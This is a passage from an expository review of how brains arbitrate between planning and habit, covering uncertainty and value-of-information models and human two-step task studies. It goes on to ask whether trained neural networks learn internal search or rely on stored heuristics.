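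The evidence from animals on changing tasks is harder to interpret. Daw and colleagues discuss recordings from monkeys that had practised a simple task in which the correct response was frequently reversed. Neurons in the striatum adjusted to each reversal sooner than those in the prefrontal cortex, but the monkeys' relearning went along with the prefrontal change. The model doesn't make a firm prediction here because long practice and simplicity should favour the cache, while reversals and closeness to the reward should favour the tree.

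### Looking for the arbitrator in the brain

If the brain compares the two controllers, activity in some part of it should reflect how reliable each one is. In *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) looked for such activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity.

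Volunteers made two choices in a row to reach coloured tokens worth money. In some periods every colour paid, while in others only one did, and that colour could change, so cached values were often wrong. The experimenters also varied how predictable the moves were. Each choice led to one of two possible next states, with odds of either 90 to 10 or 50 to 50.

The researchers did not calculate full posterior variances. They measured the cache's reliability by a running average of its reward prediction errors, ignoring their sign:

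Cache reliability = 1 − (average recent error) / (largest error so far)

One model tracked how often the planner failed to predict the next state. It then shifted weight gradually between the planner and the habitual controller, so behaviour was usually a blend of both.

People planned more when only one colour paid and when the moves were predictable, as the model required. Activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, tracked the reliability of both controllers. When people were planning, activity in the arbitrating regions was negatively coupled with activity in areas that carry cached values, but not positively coupled with activity in areas that carry planned values. *Core Reinforcement Learning Computations Underlying Distinct Behavioral Strategies* (Ding, 2025) takes this as a sign that the cache is the default and that the arbitrator holds it back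 when planning looks more reliable.

The experiment tests a model related to the 2005 model but different from it. An agent that knows a move has 50–50 odds has no uncertainty in Daw and colleagues' sense, but the next state will still surprise it half the time. Its planning would therefore count as unreliable under Lee and colleagues' measure. The finding that people plan less when moves are unpredictable agrees with the 2005 prediction about randomly branching tasks, but it doesn't show that the brain tracks uncertainty about the odds separately from randomness in the outcomes.

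Ding tested the same idea on a much larger scale, with a version of the spaceship task played by 452 people and then by another 226. In both groups, people planned more when the cache's reward errors were large and when the planner's were small. The predictability of moves had a weaker effect, which fell just short of significance in the second group. Ding suspects the effect was weaker because the unpredictable moves came after the player's only choice and did not affect which ship was better.

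Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, found the prefrontal reliability signals again in a study of 24 people, 22 of them scanned. They also gave people either two or four options at the second choice. According to the best-fitting of 117 versions of their model, people planned more when they had more options, unless the moves were also unpredictable. The researchers had expected the opposite, that four options would overwhelm planning and push people towards cached values. Daw and colleagues would predict more planning with more options, since more actions mean less data for each.

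### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that the explanation of overtraining depends on the term for computational noise. Without the 0.005k in the illustrative formula, the tree has the lower variance at every stage of training, so no habit ever forms. As *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* points out, Daw and colleagues added this noise to the estimated values without modelling the incomplete search that is meant to cause it. The objection is stronger for the lever task, because a tree with four branches hardly needs pruning.

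In the model's defence, the four branches are a simplification. A real rat can do many other things in the box, and Daw and colleagues note that a complete Bayesian solution to an unknown task is far beyond practical computation. There is also some evidence that making planning harder shifts control towards the cache. Ding describes a 2013 experiment by Otto and colleagues in which people relied more on model-free choices in the two-step task when a second task took up their working memory. More computational noise would have this effect, but people might also have planned less because planning took more effort, even if it was no less accurate.

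A simpler problem is that in the 2005 model, a habitual choice should take as long as a planned one, because both controllers finish their calculations before the comparison begins. *Modeling choice and reaction time during arbitrary visuomotor learning* adds that none of the earlier arbitration models, including this one, accounted for both what people choose and how quickly they choose it. In their original paper, Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain could instead compare uncertainties at each step of the search and fall back on cached values once searching further was no longer worth the time or energy. They expected the main results to survive this change but did not simulate it.

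The same feature of the model also raises a problem about effort, because a habit saves the brain no work if the brain has to plan to find out whether planning is worthwhile. One answer is that the 2005 model never relied on such a saving. The cache controls the lever press because its estimate is more accurate, and it should do so even if planning took no effort. Kim and colleagues offer a more practical answer, that the brain can track each controller's recent prediction errors as an easily computed substitute for its full uncertainty. To check its world model, the brain only has to compare the state it expected next with the one that arrived, which takes no search.

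Surprises about the next state reveal errors in the world model, but not the errors that come from searching it incompletely. This substitute therefore leaves out the errors that gave the cache its late advantage in the original model. Lee and colleagues instead gave their model a standing bias towards the cache, to reflect the greater effort of planning. In simulations, it too shifted from goal-directed to habitual control as training went on.

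## Choosing by the benefit and cost of planning

In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) made speed the reason for having habits, an advantage habits don't have in Daw and colleagues' model. Their agent can look up cached values almost at once, and it spends time planning only when it expects to gain more than the time is worth. Rats seem to need time to plan. At a fork in a maze, they pause and turn their heads from one path to the other before choosing, and they do this less after long training.

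### What it is worth to know an action's value

Here too, the habit system stores a distribution for each action's value, in this case a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Planning takes time but reveals the action's true value, q.

Knowing q helps only if it changes the agent's choice. Let m₁ be the stored mean of the agent's favourite action and m₂ that of the runner-up. The gain from learning q is then:

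- q − m₁, if the action is not the favourite and q is above m₁
- m₂ − q, if the action is the favourite and q is below m₂
- 0 otherwise

The agent doesn't know q before it plans, so it averages this gain over the distribution it has stored. The result is the *value of perfect information*, V. For a normal distribution it comes to

V = σφ(d/σ) − dΦ(−d/σ)

Here d is the gap between the action's mean and the mean of its closest rival, φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The agent plans about the action if

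V > R̄τ

where R̄ is the average reward it earns per second and τ is the number of seconds that planning takes. It again makes the comparison separately for each action.

Suppose action A is worth exactly 5, while the cached value of action B has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. Without planning, the agent takes A. There is a 16% chance that B is worth more than 5, and in those cases B beats A by 1.05 on average, so learning B's true value increases the expected reward by about 0.17. If the agent receives 0.5 reward per second and planning takes 0.2 seconds, the agent gives up 0.1 reward to plan. Planning is worthwhile because this is less than the expected gain.

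| Case | Gap d | Deviation σ | Value of information | Cost of planning | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 2 | 2 | 0.167 | 0.1 | Plan |
| Late in training | 2 | 0.5 | 0.000004 | 0.1 | Use the cache |
| Late in training, equal means | 0 | 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.1 | Plan |

As training continues, σ shrinks, and the agent stops planning about B once σ falls below about 1.7. When σ reaches 0.5, B's true value would have to be four standard deviations above its mean to change the choice.

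If B's mean is also 5, the same small uncertainty keeps the agent planning. B is better than A half the time, and when it is, it's better by 0.4 on average, so the information is worth 0.2. The agent would stop planning only if σ fell below 0.25. As in Daw and colleagues' model, the agent gives old trials less and less weight, so σ never shrinks to zero.

### The price of time

The cost in this rule is an *opportunity cost*, the reward the agent could have earned during the time it spends planning. Calculating it exactly would require valuing everything else the agent could do. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw explain in *Deciding How To Decide* that the average reward rate is an easy substitute, because the agent only has to keep a running average of what it earns. The same planning time therefore has a higher opportunity cost in an environment with more reward. If the agent in the example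 earned 1 per second, the opportunity cost of planning would be 0.2, and planning would not be worthwhile in any of the three cases.

The average reward can be a poor guide. Using it assumes that the agent is either fully occupied or free, although planning may take up only part of its working memory. It also leaves out effort that brings rewards later, and it changes slowly. A rat that has just become hungry loses more by waiting than a full rat does, but its average reward stays the same until it has earned more food.

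### Overtraining and equal alternatives

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray simulated the task with a lever and a food tray, and devalued the food after either 40 or 240 trials. After 40 trials, the agent was still planning, and it stopped preferring the lever at once. In the longer training, it had stopped planning after about 100 trials, so it kept pressing the lever after the food was devalued. Because the test gave no food, the agent's average reward then fell and the cached values of its two actions moved closer together. Eventually the value of information exceeded the cost of planning again, and the agent resumed planning. The rule therefore predicts that overtrained animals will start to take longer to choose some time after devaluation.

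The model also fits some facts about human reaction times. People respond more slowly when they have more options, but this difference disappears with practice. The simulated agent did the same, because it planned about every option at first and eventually stopped planning. However, its planning time rose in direct proportion to the number of options, while people's reaction times rise with the logarithm of that number.

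Both this rule and the uncertainty-based model explain why rats with two levers and two foods stay goal-directed, but they give different reasons. In the earlier model, the rat has too little experience of each lever for its cached values to become reliable. Under the 2011 rule, the two levers are worth about the same, so a small error could change which is better. The two accounts disagree about what should happen after long training if the experimenter changes the foods:

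| Actions available together | Uncertainty-based model | Value-of-information rule |
|---|---|---|
| One lever | Habit | Habit |
| Two levers, same food | Habit or planning | Planning |
| Two levers, different foods of equal value | Planning | Planning |
| Two levers, foods of very different value | Planning | Habit |

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray knew of no experiment that had tested the second or fourth case. But Kosaki and Dickinson's rats trained with two levers are a problem for the rule, because they stayed goal-directed even when only one lever was present at the test. With no equally good lever for comparison, the value of information should have been low, and the rats should have pressed from habit.

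### Raising the stakes

If people weigh the benefit of planning against its cost, they should plan more when a good choice earns a larger reward. The two-step task described earlier, with its spaceships and planets, is a poor test of this because planning earns almost no extra reward there. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), Kool, Cushman and Gershman simulated 1,000 players, ranging from pure cachers to pure planners, and found no systematic relationship between planning and reward. They also found none among 197 people.

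One reason is that the choice of ship matters little. Because of the rare transitions, the difference between the two ships is only 40% of the difference between the two planets. The chance of treasure from any alien stays between 0.25 and 0.75, so choosing the better ship improves the player's chance by at most 0.2, and usually by much less. The planner also has poor information, because it observes only whether an alien gave treasure, and a single outcome reveals little about a drifting probability.

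Kool and colleagues designed a new version in which planning does earn players more points. Each trial begins with one of two pairs of ships, chosen at random. In each pair, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other always flies to the blue one, and the planets give a varying number of points instead of treasure or nothing. Suppose a player takes a ship from the first pair to the red planet and earns a lot of points. If the next trial starts with the second pair, a planner knows which of those ships goes to red. A model-free learner has learned nothing about the second pair from that reward and has to try those ships to find out. Players who planned more earned more points, both in simulations and among 184 people, for whom the correlation was 0.55.

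Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, then varied the stakes in both versions. At the start of each trial, a cue showed players whether its rewards would be normal or multiplied by five. People who played the new version planned more when the stakes were high, but people who played the original did not. If players simply thought harder whenever more money was at stake, both groups would have planned more. So the players seem to have had some sense of whether planning would help.

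The supplement to *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* checks whether higher stakes changed something other than planning. In an analysis that let every aspect of players' behaviour vary with the stakes, the median weight on planning in the new version rose from 0.65 at low stakes to 0.87 at high stakes, where 1 means pure planning. In the original version, the median rose from 0.17 to 0.31, but the upper quartile fell and the overall change was not statistically significant. When the stakes were high, players of both versions were more consistent in choosing the option they valued more, so those playing the original had noticed the cue.

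These results are a problem for models that compare only the reliability of the two controllers, because multiplying a reward by five makes neither controller's predictions more accurate. Kool and colleagues argue that the value-of-information rule does not readily explain them either. It could explain the first result if players multiplied their cached values by the announced stakes. Both d and σ would then be five times as large, and so would V, while the cost would stay the same because R̄ is an average over many trials. But the rule would then predict more planning in the original version too, since it assumes that planning reveals the true values in both versions.

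Kool and colleagues suggest that people learn from experience how much reward each method earns in a given task, and subtract a fixed amount for the effort of planning. *When models matter* (2026) supports the claim about learning. Some participants trained on a version in which the starting pair changed often, which makes planning useful, and others on a version in which it mostly repeated. The first group planned more in a later test phase.

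### The load on working memory

Planning may have a drawback even when there is no hurry, because it uses working memory that other tasks need. Otto and colleagues tested this in *The Curse of Planning* (2013). On some trials of the original two-step task, people also had to remember two numbers that differed in value and physical size. After learning whether they had won a reward, they had to recall which side of the screen had shown the number with the larger value or size. According to Kool and colleagues, people showed almost no sign of planning on the trials with numbers.

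The memory task's effect on planning depends on how familiar people are with the main task. In *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015) had 22 people play for three days with the memory task on some trials. On the first day, the weight on planning was 0.12 lower on those trials, much as Otto and colleagues would have expected. A second group of 23 people practised for two days without the memory task, and adding it on the third day did not reduce their planning.

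Practice can therefore make planning less demanding and cached values more accurate. The first change favours planning and the second favours habit, so the length of training alone doesn't determine which method an agent should use. Economides and colleagues offer several explanations for why planning becomes less demanding. One possible explanation is that practised people do the calculation at the end of each trial and store the result for the next one. Their choice would then reflect the structure of the task, even though they only looked up a stored value when choosing.

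### Planning a few steps ahead

An agent can also plan and use the cache in a single decision, through the compromise described earlier of searching a few steps and relying on cached values for the rest. For a search of k steps, the value of an action is:

Q(s, a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ Q_cached(sₖ, aₖ)

The first k rewards come from the world model, and the last term comes from the cache. When k = 0, the agent acts purely from habit, and when k is large enough to reach the end of the task, it plans fully.

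Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, looked for the cases in between. They added a third stage to the two-step task, so that players made two choices and arrived at one of four final states. Only one of these held a reward, which stayed there for about five trials and then moved to another. Each choice usually had its common result but sometimes had its rare one. After a rewarded trial, the three strategies imply different first choices:

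| First move | Second move | Full planning | One step, then cache | Cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common | Rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare | Common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare | Rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

A full planner tries to return to the final state that held the reward. A player who plans one step ahead tries to return to the middle state, whose cached value has just gone up, regardless of whether the second move was common or rare.

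Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice, and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. The best description of both groups was a mixture of full planning and one-step planning, with no pure caching at the first choice. The hurried group relied more on one-step planning, but they also played 500 trials while the other group played 350, so extra practice might explain some of the difference. Within each group, people who relied more on cached values after planning one step also tended to use them more at the second choice, where only one move remained.

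The results suggest that time pressure shortens people's plans instead of stopping them from planning. They also make the two-step results harder to interpret, because a task with only two stages leaves no room for a partial plan at the first choice. A person who usually looks a short way ahead can therefore appear to be either planning or acting from habit.

### Does planning give perfect information?

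The value-of-information rule is least convincing at the start of a new task. The cached values are most uncertain then, so the rule gives planning its highest value. But the planner knows nothing about the task either, so the agent would do better to try something. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray acknowledge this, and reply that the planner soon learns enough to be useful. Animals can often see how a new place is laid out, and people can read instructions. Even so, planning was imperfect in their simulations, where the planner searched at most three levels and then used cached values.

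The rule assumes that the planner is accurate, so the planner's uncertainty does not affect which method the agent uses. The researchers proposed a way to test this. A rat first learns, with moderate training, to find food in the right arm of a maze. The experimenter then places it directly in that arm a few times and gives it food only at random, which makes the planner less certain but provides the cache with no information about which way to turn. The rule predicts that the rat will keep planning at the fork, whereas under the uncertainty-based model this experience could shift it towards habit. The human studies discussed earlier favour the uncertainty-based model, since Ding found that people planned more when the planner's predictions had been accurate.

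*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati, 2019) drops the assumption that planning reveals everything. Its agent decides whether to search one step further along a particular path. An extra step replaces part of an uncertain cached value with a reward predicted by the world model, and the remaining uncertainty matters less because it is discounted more. The typical shift expected in the estimate is σ√(1 − γ²), which replaces σ in the formula for V. With γ = 0.95, one step in the example with equal means is worth about 0.06, compared with 0.20 for perfect information. The agent extends the path where another step is worth most, and stops when no step is worth its cost.

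This version predicts that the agent gradually looks fewer steps ahead as its cached values improve during training, whereas under the original rule it stops planning about an action altogether. It also offers a reason why people abandon a path that begins with a large loss when they plan. Such a path is unlikely to turn out best, so exploring it would gain them little. However, the simulation that reproduced this behaviour set the number of search steps at random, so it tested how the agent chooses where to search but not how it decides when to stop.

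In the revised model, each action still has one certain result, and the value of an extra step depends entirely on discounting. If γ were 1, every further step would be worthless under the formula. In chess, by contrast, looking ahead helps partly because positions near the end of the game are easier to judge. Sezener and colleagues recognise that this is another way search can reduce uncertainty, but their formal model concentrates on discounting.

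### Can the agent judge the benefit cheaply?

This rule, like the uncertainty-based model, saves the agent no effort if deciding whether to plan takes hard thought. The agent might then need to decide whether to think about that decision too, and so on. Kool and colleagues raise this infinite regress as an objection to any model that calculates the value of information.

In the 2011 model the calculation is short because it requires no search and uses only means and standard deviations that the habit system has already stored. Keeping those distributions up to date takes much more work, but the agent does that after acting, so it doesn't delay the choice. Sezener and colleagues' agent has to compare many paths, but it can reuse most of its earlier results, because a new step changes them only if it changes which path is best or second best. Both replies address the delay before a choice,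 but they don't remove the effort of tracking the uncertainty of every cached value, which an ordinary habit doesn't require.

A rougher estimate would take less effort. Boureau and colleagues suggest that the brain could track how much better the best action usually is than a typical one, and compare this with the average reward rate. If most actions lead to similar results, careful thought is rarely worth the time. Kool and colleagues similarly propose that an agent could learn how much reward planning and habit have each brought in the past. Both estimates can mislead an agent when a familiar situation changes, because they rely on what planning was worth before.

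The value-of-information rule has the same weakness, because it estimates the benefit of planning entirely from the habit system's uncertainty. If someone tells an experienced agent that a reward has become worthless, the planner can use the news, but the uncertainty in the cached values stays as low as before. The rule therefore still assigns little benefit to planning, and the agent keeps acting out of habit. This would explain why an overtrained rat presses for food it no longer wants. It fits people less well, since extra practice did not make them less responsive to the news in de Wit and colleagues' market-crash experiment.

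## Why varied tasks could favour learned search over stored responses

In the models of Daw and colleagues and of Keramati and colleagues, the agent starts with a habit system and a planner. Each time it acts, an arbiter weighs uncertainties or costs and gives control to one of the two systems. A neural network starts with neither system and no arbiter, so training has to produce whatever it uses to choose its actions.

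### Training without an arbiter

Most networks learn by *gradient descent*. The programmer defines a *loss*, a number that falls as the network does better, such as the negative of its average reward. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. It keeps whatever lowers the loss, without comparing the reliability of a habit with that of a plan. The loss is measured over the *training distribution*, the range of situations in training, weighted by how often they occur.

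If a search and a set of *heuristics*, or rules of thumb, choose the same actions in all those situations, they have the same loss. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, pointed out on the podcast AXRP that whether training produces the search or the heuristics then depends on its *inductive bias*, the tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit equally well.

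When Keramati's agent plans, it gives up time in which it could have earned rewards. Searching takes no extra time in a feedforward network, because signals pass once through a fixed series of layers and each decision takes the same amount of arithmetic whether those layers look up a response or compare routes. But search does use up capacity, because weights that carry out a search can't also store responses. It also uses up depth, because each stage of a search that depends on the previous stage needs at least one more layer.

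A recurrent network can get around the limit on depth by continuing its search over several time steps. The delay reduces its reward if the task penalises each step or discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.95, waiting three steps before acting lowers the value of all subsequent rewards by 14%.

A network could learn its own arbiter to switch between search and stored responses if switching lowered the loss. But training would put no pressure on it to respond when an outcome loses its value unless this sometimes happened during training.

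### Counting what a network has to store

In a grid of 1,000 squares, 25 by 40 with some walls, an agent can try to move in four directions from each square. If the goal is always the same square, a table of habits needs one response for each square, or 1,000 entries. A world model needs an entry for each move from each square, or 4,000, and the agent still has to search it, so habits take less memory and less computation.

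Now suppose the goal can be any of the 1,000 squares, and the agent finds out which one at the start of each episode. The best move from a square depends on the goal, so each goal needs its own 1,000 responses. The walls don't move, so the transitions are the same for every goal.

| Possible goals | Stored responses | Stored transitions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 4,000 |
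| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,000 |

Storing one of four moves takes 2 bits, while storing one of 1,000 destinations takes about 10. If the world model stores the destination of every transition in full, the two methods take up equal space at 20 goals rather than 4. With 1,000 goals, the world model is still far smaller.

In exchange for this saving, the agent must do more computation at every decision. A simple search starts from the goal and marks the squares one move away, then those two moves away, and so on until it reaches the agent. Even without walls, going from corner to corner takes 63 moves, so the search may need 63 rounds where a habit needs one lookup. A network with one layer per round would need 63 layers. A shallower network could find all pairs of squares within two moves of each other, combine these to find pairs within four moves, then eight, and so on. This would cover 64 moves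 in six rounds, but the network would have to keep track of a million pairs at once.

Real networks don't store their responses as tables, and a short rule can replace many entries. In a grid without walls, an agent can reach any goal by comparing its own row and column with the goal's, so the million responses reduce to a very short rule. The transitions can be compressed too, since nearly all of them follow from the rule that moving right adds one to the column unless there is a wall. The advantage of search therefore depends on how many responses are hard to compress. There are few in an open field but many in a maze, where the right first move may lead away from the goal.

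Changing the walls as well as the goal strengthens the case for search. If each of 1,000 squares may or may not be a wall, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible layouts, too many for any table to cover. An agent that can see the layout can search it using only the general rule that walls block movement.

### The conditions for learned search

Hubinger and colleagues give a more general argument that varied tasks favour search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of possible policies. Good performance takes some minimum number of bits, which can come from training or from a search that the trained network runs. Training has to spread its bits over every situation the network will meet, while a search applies all of its bits to the current one.

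Suppose a task has N situations, each requiring a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits in total. It spends f(x) of them on building a search that adds x bits to each decision, and spreads the rest over the N situations. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

The researchers assume that training picks the x that makes this total largest. They leave f unspecified, so suppose that P is 1,000 and f(x) is x², which makes a stronger search increasingly expensive to build:

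| Situations | Bits from search | Bits from stored tuning | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 999.75 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 10 |

With ten situations, search hardly matters. With a hundred, it is best to spend all of the training on building the search.

Situations count as different only if they require different policies. A thousand mazes count as one situation if an agent can solve them all by keeping its hand on the left wall, however different they look. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N, the number of different situations, is vague, because situations can share broad features and differ only in detail.

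The model also assumes that building a search takes the same effort however varied the task is, on the grounds that search is a general algorithm. This is doubtful, because an efficient search usually relies on knowledge of its subject, such as which chess moves are worth considering. If that effort rose in proportion to N, the best value of x would not change with N, and variety would no longer favour search.

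*Generalisation through search.* A search can find a good action in a new situation, whereas training can correct a bad response only after the network has made it. Hubinger and colleagues pointed to Go, chess and shogi, where the best programs in 2019 combined learned heuristics with a hand-coded tree search. They thought that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-coded search would plausibly have to learn something like one.

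Training may favour simple solutions because the programmer penalises large weights or makes parts of the network share weights, or because networks tend to fit simple functions anyway. If this simplicity bias is strong enough, training could produce learned search even without varied tasks. For example, a list of every turn through one very long maze may take longer to write down than a method for solving any maze, so training on that one maze could produce a general maze-solver. But the same bias can favour habits when the responses follow a simple pattern.

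A penalty on computing time favours doing the work during training and storing the results. In what they call a speculative conjecture, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that neither the smallest nor the shallowest logic circuit that solves a problem can be running a search. Even if this is true, it has limited relevance to ordinary training, because the programmer usually fixes a network's size and depth in advance and gradient descent doesn't reduce them.

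A recurrent network can keep its intermediate results in memory and continue from them at the next time step. With ten layers, each completing one round of search, it could finish the 63-round search of the grid in seven time steps.

Even when these conditions make a search worth having, gradient descent must be able to reach it through a series of small improvements. A search may earn no reward until the network can propose actions, predict their results and compare them, whereas a single correct response earns reward straight away. Networks may therefore develop in the opposite order to the rats, with stored responses first and planning later, if at all. Hubinger and colleagues expect gradient descent to reach a search more easily in larger and more flexible networks.

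### One search for many problems

The conditions so far would favour any search that handled the training tasks. In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, johnswentworth (2022) argues that training should favour a search that accepts many different goals. johnswentworth defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem from some wide class and returns a plan that solves it.

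Part of the argument is that searches contain smaller searches. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder can first look for a way from Los Angeles to Sacramento. It can use the same procedure for both if the procedure accepts any start and destination. A network that had to solve many subproblems would save space by using one adjustable search instead of a separate one for each. If a network learned such a search, researchers might be able to give it a new goal without rebuilding it.

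The other part concerns heuristics, which tell a search where to look first. A practical search needs them because trying every path in a large problem is too slow. johnswentworth points out that useful heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. If each goal needed its own heuristic, a general search would save little. One way to find heuristics is to ignore some of the constraints. In the grid, ignoring the walls makes the distance to any goal the difference in rows plus the difference in columns. A search can then explore the squares that look closest by this measure first, and the same calculation works for all 1,000 goals.

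In a reply to the essay, Thane Ruthenis adds that the world itself pushes agents to be general, because they often face problems whose answers they could not have memorised. Training that rarely repeats an example has a similar effect.

The definition is broader than Bush and colleagues' criteria for learned search. Another reply, by Oliver Sourbut, notes that the definition seems to include solving a least-squares problem by inverting a matrix. This method takes in a problem and returns the best answer without generating or comparing alternatives. A network could therefore solve a wide range of problems by direct calculation, and researchers looking inside it for candidate plans would find none.

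johnswentworth expects training to find general-purpose search because compact solutions are easier to hit upon. If a policy needs only a few of a network's weights, the others can take almost any values, so a larger share of all possible networks carries out that policy. Ivan Vendrov disputes this in the comments. He argues that gradient descent with a penalty on large weights favours a small sum of squared weights, which isn't the same as a short description. He also thinks the argument from subproblems applies only to recurrent networks. But the point about heuristics persuaded him that training was more likely to produce an efficient search than he had thought.

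### Why heuristics might win

Vendrov had argued the opposite in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. A search can be a much shorter program than the policy it produces, but that matters only if training strongly rewards short programs. A modern network has a fixed amount of computation for each decision, and search uses it inefficiently. Even when search takes no extra time, it occupies layers that could have been running better heuristics. He concludes that inner search is much less likely than people commonly believe, but acknowledges that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent favours in realistic settings.

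Search may also generalise less well than Hubinger and colleagues suggest. In a new situation, it has to identify the available actions, predict their consequences and evaluate them. A mistake in any of these can spoil the plan. If each predicted step independently has a 95% chance of being right, a 20-step plan has only a 36% chance of being right throughout. Checking more candidate plans can make the final choice worse, because the plan that looks best is often one whose value the network has overestimated. An agent trained among solid walls might search a new grid flawlessly and still fail because its predictions didn't account for icy squares.

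This objection undermines the idea that a search can adapt to a new situation without further learning. That is realistic when the situation rearranges familiar parts, such as walls and goals, but much less so when the parts themselves are new. The objection doesn't show that habits generalise better, because they have trouble with ice as well.

Training might also produce something between learned search and stored responses. A network could have one rule for getting round corners, another for approaching doors, and a few steps of lookahead for places where it often gets trapped. Together these could cover a wide range of tasks without any one procedure that ranks whole plans by a single objective, so researchers would have no single search objective to read or edit.

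How well heuristics work depends on how much structure the task has. If every move in a game scrambled the board with a cryptographic function, heuristics would have no known pattern to exploit, and a player would have to try out sequences of moves. Most tasks that people care about have far more structure, which heuristics can exploit.

### When the world is simpler than the policy

The storage argument assumes that the rules of a task can be much simpler than the best way to act in it. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019) proved in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this can happen even when the state is a single number between 0 and 1.

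When the number is written in binary, the agent earns about 1 if the first digit after the point is a 1, and about 0 otherwise. The first digit then drops off and the others move one place to the left. One of the agent's two actions also adds 1 in the Hth place after the shift, which flips the digit there. That digit will later reach the front and earn a reward if it is a 1, so the best policy is to look at digit H + 1 before the shift and flip it only if it is 0.

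For each action, a graph of the next state against the current one has at most three straight pieces. The best action switches back and forth much more often, because digit H + 1 changes every time the state rises by a tiny amount. If H is 10, the graph of the best action has 2,048 pieces. Dong and colleagues proved that a network with a fixed number of layers needs a width that grows exponentially with H to earn even 92% of the best possible reward. An agent that plans k steps ahead and then relies on stored values can manage with about 2ᵏ times fewer pieces in its value function.

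The researchers also generated 1,000 random tasks with a horizon of ten steps and at most four pieces in the rules for each action. The best policy had more than 100 pieces in 8.6% of them. When they used a second method, designed to make the rules fluctuate more, the best policy had more than 1,000 pieces in 68.7% of the tasks. On one of these tasks, a Q-learning network with 16,384 hidden neurons never came close to the best reward, but adding a planner that looked three steps ahead with a learned world model was enough to reach it.

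The result depends on how the network receives the state. A network given each binary digit separately would only have to read one of them. The result also depends on depth, because the number of pieces a network can represent may grow exponentially with its number of layers. Values can also be simpler to represent than the world. When an environment is full of complicated detail that has no effect on reward, an agent can act well using simple values, while an accurate world model would be enormous.

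Dong and colleagues found no such gap in more realistic tasks, including a simulated humanoid and a robotic hand turning a cube. Large enough networks matched the best known performance on all of these tasks without planning. They also tried a deep network whose layers imitated a planner's steps. This network could in principle represent the complicated value function, but it was hard to train even on a toy task. That is some evidence that gradient descent can fail to learn search even when search would help.

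Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a wider gap between representing a task's rules and finding its best action by building hard logic puzzles into decision tasks. In one family of tasks, a small circuit of fixed depth can represent the rules, but finding the best action is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. An agent could store these rules compactly, but a search inside the network would still have to solve the puzzle, which takes known methods exponentially many steps in the worst case.

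In their second family, the rules and the best policy are both simple, but the exact values of actions are hard to compute. A network could store good responses easily while struggling to store accurate values, so the difficulty of caching values doesn't always count against habits. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had earlier found that values can be harder to compute than rules, using a task whose values reveal whether most of a string of bits are ones. Small circuits of fixed depth can't compute this, but a single artificial neuron can by adding up its inputs, so results about circuits don't always carry over to networks.

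### Why a world model does not imply search

Dong and colleagues show what a network can represent, while Richens and colleagues prove what a capable agent must have learned.

The either-or goals in its proof work like bets. Suppose trying to move right from one slippery square of the grid succeeds 35% of the time, and the agent will make 20 attempts. It can move up first and aim for at most k successes, or move down first and aim for more than k. When k is 6, the chance of at most 6 successes is 42%, so the agent should move down. When k is 7, the chance of at most 7 is 60%, so it should move up. An observer who sees the agent switch between 6 and 7 can infer that the probability of success is about a third. More attempts would give a closer estimate.

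The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't choose its actions at random, and that the environment is finite, has rules that never change, and lets the agent get from any state to any other. It also doesn't allow for agents that fail some goals completely, as real agents often do, so the researchers tested a less capable agent in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed some goals of every length they tried, but they still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

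The recovered model can be incomplete, because an agent may do well without knowing about very rare transitions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* also notes that a world model need not capture every aspect of the environment.

An agent can satisfy the theorem without planning. The table of a million habits, for example, contains a complete world model, even though an agent using it only ever looks up one entry at a time. To find out whether a wall separates two neighbouring squares, we can look up the response for one square when the other is the goal. If the response is to move straight to the goal, there is no wall. Repeating this for every pair of neighbours reveals the whole layout.

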